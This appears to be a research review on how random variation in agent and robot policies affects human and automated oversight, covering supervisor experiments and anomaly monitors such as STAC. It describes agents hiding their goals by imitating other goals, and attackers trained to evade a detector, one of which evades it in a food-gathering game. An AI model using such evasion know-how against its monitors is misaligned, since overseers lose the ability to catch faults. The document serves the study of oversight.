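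Later results on exaggeration are mixed. For *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions* (2018), Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues filmed 14 people reaching for one of two bottles. When the participants tried to show an observer which bottle they wanted, they moved more slowly, opened their hands earlier and often changed their grip, but they rarely exaggerated the path of the hand. The team then showed 30 people 96 videos of a simulated robot arm using different combinations of these cues. The researchers scored each guess as the fraction of the video the person had watched, or 1 if the guess was wrong, so lower was better. Exaggeration alone worsened the average score from 0.53 to 0.63. All four cues together gave the best score, 0.44.

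Kebüde and colleagues suggest that exaggeration may have failed because people saw the arm on a flat screen from a single angle. *Using Legibility to Improve Interactions with Agents during Multi-User Interactions* (Faria, 2023) reports a study in which viewpoint did seem to matter. In it, 315 people watched a simulated arm from one of three positions around a table, with its motion optimized either for a single position or for the average of all three. Among the people who identified the target correctly, 80% of those who saw the averaged motion needed only the shortest clip, compared with 69% of those who saw the single-position motion. A motion that is clear to someone in front of the robot may therefore mislead a supervisor watching through a camera on the side wall.

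*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) studied people meeting a robot in a hallway. It compared motion that showed the robot's destination with motion that showed which side it would pass on. It found that the benefit of legible motion depended on which of these the robot showed and on whether the person was distracted.

### What random variation does to the inference

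The exaggerated paths in these experiments departed from the expected path in a chosen direction, and random departures wouldn't have the same effect. If the robot heading for the right-hand door swung 3 m to the left or right at random, observers would give the correct door a probability of 73% half the time and 27% the other half. The average is 50%, which is lower than the 55% from going straight, and the robot would also travel further.

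A simpler model shows how quickly random variation slows an observer down. Suppose an agent has one of two equally likely goals, and each action fits one goal or the other. If a fraction p of its actions fit the true goal, then each action gives the observer on average

(2p − 1) × ln [p / (1 − p)]

nats of evidence for that goal. To be 95% confident, the observer needs odds of 19 to 1, or ln 19 = 2.94 nats. When 90% of actions fit the true goal, each contributes 1.76 nats on average, so the observer needs about two. When only 60% fit, each contributes 0.08 nats, and the observer needs about 36. The numbers in between are about four actions at 80% and nine at 70%. Two actions may take the hospital robot a few seconds, but by the 36th it may already be inside the wrong ward.

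(These figures divide the evidence needed by the average evidence per action. Since actions come in whole numbers, the exact averages are slightly higher, at 2.5 and 40.)

The calculation assumes that the observer knows how noisy the agent is. Suppose the observer believes that 90% of the actions fit the true goal, but only 60% do. The observer will feel sure as soon as actions fitting one goal outnumber the others by two, and will pick the wrong goal 31% of the time. Assuming 60% when the truth is 90% is safer but slower. The observer will then wait for a lead of eight, which takes about ten actions, when two or three would have been enough.

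Real observers may not keep to a fixed list of goals. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) collected 264 statements from people who had watched reinforcement-learning agents learn to cross a grid. One person thought the agent was "just trying out different moves", while another described a regular system of steps down and to the right. Some people took exploration to be the goal itself and said the agent wanted to understand its environment. This suggests that people may interpret varied actions as exploration, which would be right for an agent that is still learning but could also lead them to excuse a fault.

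### Legible policies

The work on robot arms concerns single movements. Researchers extend it to agents that make a series of decisions by using the Markov decision process, a model in which an agent chooses an action in each state, receives a reward and moves to another state with some probability. One method for making such an agent's goal clear, the policy legible Markov decision problem (PoLMDP), rewards the agent for actions that distinguish its goal from the alternatives.

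Let Qₙ(x, a) be the total future reward that an agent with goal n can expect if it takes action a in state x and acts optimally from then on. Faria defines the legible reward for goal n as

r_leg(x, a) = exp(βQₙ(x, a)) / Σₘ exp(βQₘ(x, a)),

where β sets how sharply the reward responds to differences in value. The sum runs over the possible goals and not over the possible actions. Suppose β is 1, and one action is worth 9 to an agent with the true goal and also 9 to an agent with the only other goal. Its legible reward is 0.5. A second action, worth 8 to an agent with the true goal but only 6 to one with the other, has a legible reward of 0.88. An ordinary agent would take the first action because it pays more, and a PoLMDP agent would favor the second because it gives more away.

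The method treats each action separately from the agent's earlier ones. This leaves out some of what a real observer would remember but makes the problem much easier to solve. Faria compared PoLMDP with an earlier method that tracks the observer's beliefs over the whole history, giving each up to two hours per problem. The earlier method failed on 40–60% of the problems in most tests, while PoLMDP never failed. Each method produced slightly more legible behavior by its own measure.

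*Guess what I'm doing* (2022) uses PoLMDP's policies as demonstrations for a program that learns an agent's goal from examples. When the examples formed one continuous path, Faria found no significant difference between learning from the legible policy and from the ordinary optimal one. Faria also ran an online study in which people guessed which colored area of a maze a robot was heading for. Each participant saw either the legible policy or the optimal one, and those who saw the legible policy inferred the goal more easily.

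This is better evidence about oversight than the experiments with arms, because people watched an agent make successive decisions and only the policies differed. But it doesn't test a randomized policy. The optimal policy was deterministic, and people still found its goal harder to infer. The maze did have some randomness, since each move had a 15% chance of failing and leaving the robot in place, but Faria chose this type of failure so that it wouldn't affect legibility. If the robot had sometimes moved in the wrong direction, both groups would probably have done worse.

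Recent work applies legibility to agents trained by reinforcement learning and to observers with a limited view:

- Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, trained pairs of neural-network agents to collect food on a grid. A leader knew the order in which to collect the items, and a follower had to infer it from the leader's moves. They ran 250 simulations per condition on each of seven grid sizes, and teams with a legible leader performed as well as or better than teams with an optimal one.
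- *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) considers observers who can see the agent only in some places. One of its test grids offers the agent a longer path to its goal that passes through more visible cells.
- *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) lets a designer set the degree of legibility anywhere from ambiguous to very clear, but tests this only in simulation.
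- *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) has a robot arm show, by the way it moves, what it believes its user wants. The robot also signals how confident it is by adjusting how much of the control it takes.

Legibility and entropy can come apart, and a formula from *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018) makes it possible to say exactly how. That paper trains agents to maximize their reward plus a multiple of the mutual information between action and goal, which measures how much an action tells an observer who can see the agent's situation. A positive multiple trains the agent to signal its goal, and a negative one trains it to hide it. The mutual information is

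I(A; G | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, G).

The first term is the observer's uncertainty about the next action when they don't know the goal. The second is the uncertainty that remains once they know the goal, which is the entropy of the policy.

Suppose the robot is equally likely to be going to ward A or ward B, and that east is the better direction for ward A and west for ward B.

| Choice at the junction | Policy entropy (bits) | Information about the goal (bits) |
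|---|---|---|
| East for both wards | 0 | 0 |
| East for A, west for B | 0 | 1 |
| Either of two east corridors for A, either of two west corridors for B | 1 | 1 |
| The suitable direction 90% of the time | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| The suitable direction 60% of the time | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The first two robots are both deterministic, but only the second reveals its goal. Training that only lowers an agent's entropy rate could produce either of them. The first robot shows that an agent can hide its goal without any randomness, by doing what an agent with a different goal would do. The third robot is as random as a coin toss, but this doesn't make its goal harder to infer, because both of its options point to the same ward. In the last two rows, the randomness obscures the goal because it makes the robot act as if it were going to the other ward.

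### Inferring the goal of a faulty agent

An overseer who can infer the agent's goal has a good chance of catching one important anomaly, an agent pursuing the wrong goal. If the robot should be taking medicine to ward A and is clearly heading for ward B, the overseer doesn't need to know how often it usually takes each corridor. But this inference can miss other faults, or even produce false confidence. Suppose a fault makes the robot choose its actions by coin toss, so it isn't pursuing any goal. An observer who considers only two goals, and believes that 90% of actions fit the true one, will still become more than 95% confident in one of them after an average of four actions.

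The observer can avoid this by adding "something is wrong" to the list of explanations, as some of Dragan and Srinivasa's participants seem to have done when they decided that the dot was going to neither goal. Telling a noisy agent from a broken one will then take time. If an overseer knows the goal and has one false alarm per 10,000 actions, Lorden's formula gives the number of actions needed to detect the coin-tossing fault. The overseer would need about 18 actions if the robot normally takes the suitable action 90% of the time, and about 450 if it normally does so 60% of the time.

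It isn't clear how well people do this in practice. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) is closer to oversight than the other studies because it concerns people who supervise a robot and correct its mistakes. It notes that earlier research found that legible motion increases people's trust and sense of safety, but largely left open how it affects their corrections. More trust would help an overseer who worries about harmless variation, but it could also make them more likely to overlook a real fault.

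## What experiments on human supervisors show

Experiments on people who supervise imperfect machines have produced results that seem to conflict. Two found that people cope worse with a machine whose errors are erratic. Another found that people catch more of a machine's failures when its reliability keeps changing. These experiments varied how often a machine was wrong, or in what pattern, rather than randomizing an agent's policy, so they are only indirect evidence about an agent that varies among good actions. They suggest that variation can keep a supervisor attentive while making the machine harder to understand.

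### Learning where a machine goes wrong

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied people who get advice from an AI system and must decide each time whether to take it. These people need to know the system's error boundary, the line between the situations it handles correctly and those it gets wrong. A doctor who knows that a program misjudges young patients with low blood pressure can overrule it for those patients and rely on it for the rest.

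An error boundary is stochastic if the features the person can see don't determine whether the system will be wrong. Suppose the program is right about 10% of those young patients, and the doctor can't tell which 10%. The boundary is then stochastic even if the program is deterministic, because the program may be using a test result the doctor hasn't seen. Bansal and colleagues give two other causes. A model may be too simple to get every case near the boundary right, and the outcome it predicts may be partly random.

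For each condition of their experiment, they hired 25 workers online and excluded the worst-performing quarter to remove people who weren't trying. Each worker watched objects pass along a simulated assembly line while an AI system called Marvin judged whether each one was defective. The worker could accept Marvin's judgment or press a button to compute the right answer. Accepting a correct judgment earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing the answer earned nothing. The researchers chose the rule for defects at random, so prior knowledge of defects didn't help, and workers had to learn when Marvin was wrong to score well.

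Marvin's errors depended on whether an object fell in a region that a short phrase could describe, such as "small circles". The payoffs in this table follow from the error rates.

| Error rate outside the region | Error rate inside | Average payoff from accepting outside | Average payoff from accepting inside | Share of workers choosing correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | +4 cents | −16 cents | rose towards 100% |
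| 0% | 85% | +4 cents | −13 cents | rose towards 100% |
| 0% | 70% | +4 cents | −10 cents | rose towards 100% |
| 15% | 85% | +1 cent | −13 cents | stayed near 50% |

Even the clean boundary in the first row took time to learn. One worker discovered that Marvin was wrong about small red circles, then was fooled by small blue ones, and made most of their mistakes before round 45. More noise inside the region made learning harder. At the 70% rate, fewer than half of the workers trusted Marvin in some rounds when it was right. If those rounds involved objects inside the region, this was sensible, because a worker who can't tell when Marvin is right there does best to reject its advice on every object in the region.

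In the first three rows, Marvin is never wrong outside the region, so one error proves that an object is inside it, just as one B proves a fault if a healthy agent never takes B. In the last row, which is the important one, an error is only about six times as likely inside the region as outside it (0.85/0.15).

That is still a lot of evidence. If objects have three features with two possible values each, and the region combines two of the features, as "small circles" does, there are only 12 possible regions. A program applying Bayes' rule to Marvin's record would usually find the right one within a few dozen objects. So a lack of information probably doesn't explain why the workers did so badly. They may have treated each error as information about that particular object, which works well unless some of the errors are random.

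The payments may also be part of the explanation. Outside the region, accepting Marvin's judgment was worth 4 cents in the first three conditions but only 1 cent in the last. A worker in the last condition who gave up and computed every answer lost very little, so some may have seen no point in learning the boundary. The experiment can't separate this indifference from confusion, so a version that kept the reward for learning constant would be more convincing.

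A deterministic pattern of errors can also be hard to learn. Bansal and colleagues tested deterministic patterns that took two phrases to describe, such as "red squares and small circles", and people scored lower than with one-phrase patterns. Scores also generally fell as the objects gained more visible features. A deterministic agent with a convoluted pattern of failures could therefore be harder to supervise than a slightly random agent with a simple one. The researchers recommend making errors simple to describe and as free of randomness as possible, even if that slightly reduces accuracy.

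### Errors in a constant direction

Marvin's supervisors had time to think about each object, whereas participants in *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021) had to correct an agent in real time. This experiment has the same 30 participants and the same main results as *Impact of Agent Reliability and Predictability on Trust* (2020), so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

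The participants, mostly postgraduate students, played a game in which they shot down missiles falling on cities. An agent aimed the gun, but only the participant could fire it or take over the aiming, which they could do at any time. When the agents played alone, the two reliable ones hit about 70% of the missiles and the two unreliable ones about 30%.

Every agent's aim had some random error, which was larger for the unreliable agents. One agent in each pair also missed in a constant direction, such as above and to the right of the target. The researchers picked this direction at random for each participant. The "predictable" agents were therefore not deterministic, but their shots scattered around a point that a person could learn.

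| Agent | Missiles destroyed | Seconds of manual aiming per 90-second round | Workload score | Trust (1–11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, constant direction | 82% | 5.3 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Reliable, random | 72% | 10.6 | 11.6 | 6.3 |
| Unreliable, constant direction | 60% | 24.2 | 14.6 | 2.2 |
| Unreliable, random | 58% | 27.7 | 15.5 | 2.2 |
| No agent | 64% | 25.1 | – | – |

With the reliable agents, predictable errors helped on every measure. People destroyed more missiles, spent half as long correcting the aim, found the work easier and trusted the agent more. This makes sense because a person who knows that the gun always points too high can allow for it before firing. With the unreliable agents, predictability slightly reduced workload but otherwise made little difference. People did slightly worse with either of those agents than with none, and they took over the aiming for about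 as long as when they played alone.

These results are more relevant to teamwork than to oversight. The researchers treat less manual aiming as greater reliance on the agent, which was a good thing in this game when the agent was reliable. But no agent developed a fault partway through, so the experiment didn't test whether people would notice one. If the gun that always pointed too high had begun to point too low, people who were used to its error might have noticed at once, or they might have relaxed too much to notice. People's trust also correlated more strongly with manual aiming time (−0.80), which reflects the effort of correcting an agent, than with the share of missiles destroyed (0.61). An overseer's trust may therefore reflect how much work an agent makes for them more than how well it performs.

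People seem less sensitive to the pattern of errors when they are deciding whether to use a system at all. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

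The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Whether the failures were on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference. If participants expected the tool to do as well for them as in the demonstration, its value to them fell from 45 cents to 25, so their bids reacted much less than they should have. (Their own skill at writing prompts also affected their chances, which may explain some of this.)

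Both patterns were easy to spot, and Anthis and colleagues left randomly distributed errors to future work. They expect that an error pattern people can't see would reduce reliance more than a surprising pattern people can see. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared patterns of AI error.

### Steady automation and inattention

The evidence in favor of variation comes from the flight-simulator research on complacency introduced earlier. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) seems to describe the first of the two experiments that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 1993, so these papers are not independent either.

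In the 1992 report, 24 adults used a joystick to keep a target centered and managed the aircraft's fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored four gauges for malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred at unpredictable moments in every ten-minute block. When the routine detected one, a red light came on and the routine fixed the problem. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key.

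For some participants, the routine always caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in each block (87.5%), leaving two for the person. For others, it always caught nine (56.25%), leaving seven. For the rest, it alternated between these levels every ten minutes. The researchers expected constant reliability to make people complacent, based on a psychological theory that people who encounter something in a routine setting tend to form a fixed view of it and stop examining it.

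The results fit this prediction. The constant and alternating groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but the alternating group did better in all eleven later blocks. After the fourth block, it was catching more than 80% of the malfunctions that the routine missed, while the constant group's rate stayed low. When the researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

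The alternating group was no slower to respond and did no worse at steering or managing fuel, so it didn't catch more failures by neglecting its other tasks. The number of failures can't explain its advantage either. Within the constant group, there was no significant difference in complacency between people with an unreliable routine, who had seven failures to catch in every block, and people with a reliable one, who had two. The study's main weakness is its size, with only 24 people divided among four schedules.

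The effect also depends on people having other tasks, since it disappeared in the 1993 study when monitoring was the only task. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, concludes that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects both experts and beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

Later work also suggests that a machine's reliability affects a busy supervisor less than one might expect. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people watched several automated displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. They detected failures about equally well at each level, and eye tracking showed that they divided their attention roughly equally instead of concentrating on the least reliable display. They did worse when their workload was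 high. They also overlooked about 2.5 times as many errors in which the automation failed to report a real problem as errors in which it gave a false alarm. This is discouraging for overseeing randomized agents, whose faults may look like ordinary behavior and so give no signal.

Outside the laboratory, lower-quality AI advice seems to keep some professionals alert. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes a field experiment in which 181 recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés with AI recommendations of differing quality. Recruiters with the lower-quality AI were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. This is weak evidence that randomness keeps supervisors alert, because the experiment varied how good the advice was, and people ought to follow bad advice less often.

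Another experiment in the 1992 report more closely resembles overseeing an agent whose behavior varies. Software took over one of three tasks at a time, and its normal output included small perturbations so that the screen wouldn't look frozen. The software occasionally made errors, such as letting the target drift slowly or responding late to a gauge. People reported noticing only 50% of the errors in steering, 40% in watching the gauges and 25% in managing fuel. They may have forgotten some of the errors they noticed, since they reported them only after a block had ended. The experiment also didn't test perfectly steady software for comparison, so it can't show whether the perturbations hid any errors.

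### Looking and recognizing

To catch a fault, a supervisor has to be looking at the time and then has to recognize what they see:

P(catch) = P(look) × P(recognize, given a look).

In the flight simulator, people with nothing else to do rarely missed a malfunctioning gauge, because its pointer was in the wrong place. The experiment therefore mostly measured whether people looked, and changing reliability made them look more. On the assembly line, workers already had to look at every object to make a decision about it. Their difficulty was recognizing which of Marvin's judgments to reject, and noise on both sides of the boundary made that much harder. The missile game was similar, since players had to watch the gun to fire it.

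The experiments also differed in what they varied. In the simulator, the automation's reliability alternated on a regular schedule that an attentive participant could have worked out. Individual malfunctions came at unpredictable times in every group, including the complacent one. People apparently stayed alert because the amount of work the automation left them changed, not because its individual actions were irregular.

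A randomized policy might change both how often a supervisor looks and how often she recognizes the faults she sees. Suppose a nurse glances at 40% of a deterministic robot's trips and recognizes the fault in 95% of the faulty trips she sees. She catches 38% of faults. Now suppose a randomized robot is interesting enough that she looks at 80% of its trips, but its faults resemble its normal behavior so closely that she recognizes only 30% of those she sees. She catches 24%. Looking twice as often would help her catch more faults only if she could still recognize more than 47.5% of those she saw.

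Harmless variation is also unlikely to make the nurse look more often. In the simulator, the changes mattered to participants because the less reliable blocks left them more to fix. In the missile game, people spent twice as long aiming for themselves when a reliable agent's errors were random, but those were real errors that made them lose missiles. When a robot takes the west corridor on a tenth of its trips by design, the nurse has nothing to fix. Once she learns this, she has good reason to stop paying attention to west trips, including those caused by a fault.

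An employer could keep supervisors attentive without randomizing the agent by relieving them of other work or giving them fewer agents to watch, since complacency depends on people being busy. This costs money, but it doesn't make the agent's normal behavior harder to recognize. Making an agent alternate between different patterns of failure would be risky, because people would have to keep relearning which situations it handles badly. Bansal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which replacing a system with a more accurate one could make the human–AI team perform worse, because the new system made mistakes where people had learned to trust the old one.

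### Mistaking noise for change

Even an attentive supervisor may misjudge whether a run of odd behavior is chance or a real change. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) studied this with sequences of red and blue balls. Participants estimated the probability that the source of the balls had switched from one urn to another. They knew how different the urns were and how likely a switch was, but gave these facts too little weight and the latest balls too much. As a result, they overreacted when each ball was weak evidence and switches were rare, and underreacted when each ball was strong evidence and switches were common.

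People tend to overreact to randomized agents with rare faults. Suppose a healthy robot goes west on 10% of trips, a faulty one on 30%, and one trip in 1,000 is faulty. A single west trip is three times as likely if the robot is faulty, but it raises the probability of a fault only from 0.1% to 0.3%. An overseer who focuses mainly on the threefold difference will raise far too many alarms. With a nearly deterministic agent whose software changes often, an overseer may make the opposite mistake and be too slow to accept strong evidence.

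Williams and Griffiths (2013), in *Why Are People Bad at Detecting Randomness?*, argue that people struggle partly because the problem itself is hard. A fair coin is a special case of a coin with an unknown bias, so a biased coin could produce any sequence that a fair coin does. If an observer compares a fair coin with one whose bias could equally well be anything, ten heads in ten tosses favor the biased coin by 93 to 1. Five heads in ten, the strongest possible evidence of fairness from ten tosses, favor the fair coin by only 2.7 to 1, and 50 heads in 100 by only 8 to 1.

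Someone overseeing a robot that should use each of two corridors half the time is in the same position. Ten trips can be enough to show that something is wrong, but even 100 trips can't give comparably strong evidence that everything is fine. People who stay suspicious of a randomized agent after watching it behave normally for a while may therefore be reasonable.

### Noticing that an aid has become worse

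The most relevant experiment varied how often a machine normally made errors and measured whether people noticed when it became less reliable. In Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. They typically spent 60 items learning how reliable the aid was, which was either 75% or 90%. Over the next 100 items, its reliability either stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Participants pressed a "Failure" button if they thought it had dropped. Each person completed 12 scenarios.

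The researchers fitted a statistical model to the reports. For a typical participant, the model gives these probabilities of having pressed the button by the end of the 100 items:

| Actual change in reliability | Aid that starts at 75% | Aid that starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| Drop of 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| Drop of 10 points | 91% | 94% |

Tan and colleagues emphasize that people were slower to suspect the better aid. After 100 items, its reliability had to drop by 4.6 points before a typical person had a 50% chance of reporting a failure, compared with 2.5 points for the worse aid. They suggest that a good early record leads people to dismiss the first errors as chance, which fits the research on complacency.

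However, the first row of the table shows that people using the worse aid also reported failures more often when nothing had happened, which partly explains why they were quick to report real ones. In the terms of signal detection theory, they were more biased towards raising the alarm but less sensitive to real changes. A 10-point drop raised the probability of a report by 60 percentage points with the worse aid and by 86 with the better one. Someone who has to investigate every report would probably prefer the better aid, even though people using it were more likely to miss a 5-point drop.

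This agrees with the theory of detection. A drop in reliability from 90% to 80% doubles the number of errors, while a drop from 75% to 65% raises it by 40%. The same 10-point loss therefore gives an observer about 1.8 times as much evidence when the aid starts out more reliable (a divergence of about 0.044 nats per item, compared with 0.025). People also needed time to collect this evidence. After 20 items, the probability that they had reported a 10-point drop was about 14% with either aid.

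Participants differed widely in how readily they reported failures. When the worse aid had not changed, someone one standard deviation more inclined than average to report failures had a 75% chance of raising a false alarm, compared with 6% for someone one standard deviation less inclined. Choosing or training the supervisor may therefore matter as much as making the machine less noisy.

The experiment has two main limitations as evidence about randomized policies. First, the noise consisted of mistakes, so the noisier aid was also a worse aid. Second, reliability dropped in two-thirds of the scenarios, and participants knew they were supposed to watch for drops. Real faults are usually much rarer, and a supervisor who hasn't seen one for months may be much slower to report the next.

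Tan and colleagues recommend displays that summarize an aid's recent performance and show trends early, so that people can combine scattered errors into evidence of a change. Like a CUSUM detector, such a display would keep a running total, which people find hard to do in their heads.

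## Automated monitors for robots with many acceptable behaviors

Software can easily watch every action and keep such a running total, but it needs a description of normal behavior, and a simple description can fail when a robot has several good options. Suppose the hospital robot meets a bed parked in a corridor and can pass 1 m to the left or right of the bed's center. If the monitor treats only the left path as normal, it will raise a false alarm whenever the robot passes on the right. If an engineer widens the tolerance to 2 m to stop these alarms, the monitor will also accept a path straight through the bed. Averaging past paths is worse. If the robot goes left half the time, its average path runs through the middle of the bed, so the monitor would rate a collision course as perfectly normal.

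### Comparing plans instead of actions

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations. People do the same task in different ways, so these robots learn several ways too. The robots in the study used diffusion policies, which refine random numbers into a plan and so can produce quite different plans in the same situation. The paper's monitor, STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), is based on the idea that a healthy robot may plan to pass an obstacle on either side but shouldn't keep switching between the two.

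The robot plans its next 16 actions, carries out the first few and then plans again. If it carries out four, the last 12 actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 12 of the new one. STAC uses this overlap:

1. Each time the robot plans, STAC samples a whole batch of plans from the policy, not just the one the robot will follow.
2. When the robot plans again, STAC samples a new batch and keeps only the part of each plan that overlaps with the old batch.
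3. It measures how much the two batches differ as distributions.
4. It adds the difference to a running total for the task.
5. It raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold.

For the third step, the researchers mainly used the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It compares how similar plans are within each batch with how similar they are between batches:

MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)], where k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / β).

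Here a and a′ are plans from the old batch, b and b′ are plans from the new one, and β sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

At the parked bed, we can describe each plan by its distance left or right of the bed's center, in meters, and set β to 1. Two plans then have a similarity of 1 if they go to the same side and 0.02 if they go to opposite sides. If half the plans in each batch go left and half go right, the MMD is zero, even though two plans picked at random would disagree half the time. If the robot then starts to move left and all its new plans go left, the MMD is 0.49. If all its plans switch from left to right, it is 1.96. A successful run might include one commitment to a side, but a robot that keeps switching sides adds nearly 2 to its total at every switch.

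Engineers can set the threshold using only successful runs, so they don't have to collect examples of failure. Agia and colleagues ran each robot in conditions it handled well, kept 50 successful runs in simulation or 10 on a real robot, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of their final totals. The total can only rise, so a run that ends below the threshold was never above it. About 5% of similar successful runs should therefore cause a false alarm.

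A threshold calibrated on only ten runs can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11, or 9%. The guarantee also doesn't cover unfamiliar conditions, even if the robot handles them well. The researchers removed runs in which the robot succeeded but jittered, because keeping them would have made jitter part of the baseline. When they calibrated on the human demonstrations instead of the robot's own runs, false alarms rose significantly. STAC's total never falls, unlike a CUSUM detector's, so a robot that works all day would need to start a new total for each task.

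### What STAC catches

The table gives the share of failed runs, then of successful runs, in which each monitor raised an alarm. The "nearest plan" monitor, a simpler alternative, measures the distance from the plan the robot was following to the closest plan in the new batch.

| Task and type of failure | STAC | Nearest plan | STAC plus video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, erratic | 99% / 6% | 100% / 23% | 100% / 13% |
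| Pushing a chair (real robot) | 80% / 10% | 70% / 20% | 100% / 10% |
| Closing a box, mostly consistent | 65% / 3% | 71% / 3% | 96% / 14% |
| Covering an object, consistent | 12% / 7% | 9% / 7% | 88% / 11% |

(The chair results come from only ten failures and ten successes, and STAC measured the difference between batches there with a version of the KL divergence.)

In the first row, both monitors were tested on the same policy and caught nearly all the failures, but the nearest-plan monitor raised about four times as many false alarms. When the box was an unfamiliar size, that monitor flagged 73% of the successful runs. It also did poorly on pushing a T-shaped block into place, a task with many solutions, which Agia and colleagues attribute to its sensitivity to random sampling. This is fairly direct evidence that how much a randomized policy interferes with monitoring depends on how the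 monitor represents normal behavior.

Another alternative raised an alarm when the plans within a batch varied widely. It caught only 26% of the erratic failures with the box. Agia and colleagues point out that when a task has several solutions, successful runs can vary a lot too.

STAC's detection rate also depends on the time between the plans it compares. In the block-pushing task, it detected 95% of failures when the robot replanned every eight steps, 78% when it replanned every four and 61% when it replanned every two. So little changes in two steps that successive batches look alike even when the robot is failing. False alarms stayed below 5% throughout. Replanning more often also changes how the robot behaves, so the experiment didn't completely isolate the effect on the monitor. The researchers suggest a shorter gap in fast-changing or random environments, because a robot that is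 working properly has good reason to revise its plans over a long one.

STAC takes more computation to run when the policy is more random. If a policy is evenly split between left and right, the share of plans going left typically differs by about 12 percentage points between two batches of 32 plans, just by chance. With batches of 256, it differs by about 4. The researchers used 32 plans for the box and cloth tasks and 256 for the two tasks with more varied solutions. They didn't vary a policy's randomness on a fixed task, so their results don't show how much a more random policy reduces STAC's accuracy. STAC also needs access to the policy, whereas a nurse or a monitor made by another company can observe only the one plan that the robot carries out.

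### Robots that are consistently wrong

STAC caught only 12% of failures in the last row of the table because the robot's successive plans were consistent even when it failed. The robot was supposed to cover a box with a cloth, but when the box was in an unfamiliar position, it tended to let go of the cloth before reaching the box. Making the policy deterministic would not have helped, since a predictable robot can still drop the cloth in the wrong place.

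Agia and colleagues therefore added a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. Twice per run, the model was given a description of the task and a video of the robot so far, and classified whether the robot was failing. The system flagged a run if either monitor raised an alarm. This raised detection in the cloth task to 88% but added false alarms. GPT-4o classified every successful run of the box task as a failure when it was given only a single image instead of the video. It also took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable for a misplaced cloth but too slow for a robot approaching a staircase. These were 2024 models, and current ones would probably do better.

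### Scoring each action by its probability

A monitor without access to the robot's plans can instead learn to predict its actions. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had teams of simulated agents watch one another for signs that an attacker had taken one over. Each agent used a neural network to turn its own observations into a probability for each action a teammate might take next. It then scored the action the teammate actually took:

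score = ln [p(action taken) / p(most probable action)].

The agent averages these scores over time and raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold. More than one action can be acceptable, since two equally probable actions both score zero. An alarm requires a run of actions to which the network assigns low probability.

The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random attacked game as more suspicious than a random normal one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Across four game scenarios, the AUC was between 0.98 and 1 when the attacker controlled a teammate's actions, and between 0.87 and 1 when the attacker corrupted the teammate's observations.

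Randomness affected how long detection took. In a battle game with more than ten possible actions, the network gave some actions very low probabilities, so an attacker who used one stood out. Detection took fewer than ten steps on average, in games of up to 150 steps, with almost no false alarms. In the opening steps of a game of tag, which had only five actions, the network gave them almost equal probabilities. Scores in those steps stayed near zero with or without an attack, and detection took up a larger share of the 25-step game. The two games differ in other ways, but the difference in detection time fits the theory of detection well.

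The hospital robot example shows why the score stops working. The last column is for a robot with a fault that makes it choose its corridor by coin toss.

| Normal policy | Score for going west | Average score, healthy | Average score, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| East 90%, west 10% | −2.20 | −0.22 | −1.10 |
| East 60%, west 40% | −0.41 | −0.16 | −0.20 |
| East 50%, west 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No monitor could detect the coin-toss fault in a 50/50 robot, but this score would also miss a 50/50 robot that got stuck going west, because every trip would still score zero. A CUSUM detector tuned to detect getting stuck going west would raise the alarm after 14 such trips, even if it allowed only one false alarm per 10,000 trips. Some missed faults that seem to result from a random policy therefore result from the choice of score.

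An attacker can also exploit the variation. Kazari and colleagues trained attackers that knew how the detector worked and tried to keep their scores normal. In most games, avoiding detection forced them to act so much like the original agent that they did less harm. But in a food-gathering game, one attacker did as much damage as the most harmful attack, and the detector caught it only about 20% of the time. The researchers suggest that the agents may have seen too little of one another's situations, or that the task needed such precise cooperation that a small deviation could ruin it.

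In a later version, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to continuous actions, such as the force a motor applies. The network now predicts a bell curve, with a mean μ and a covariance Σ that describes its spread. The score for an action a is

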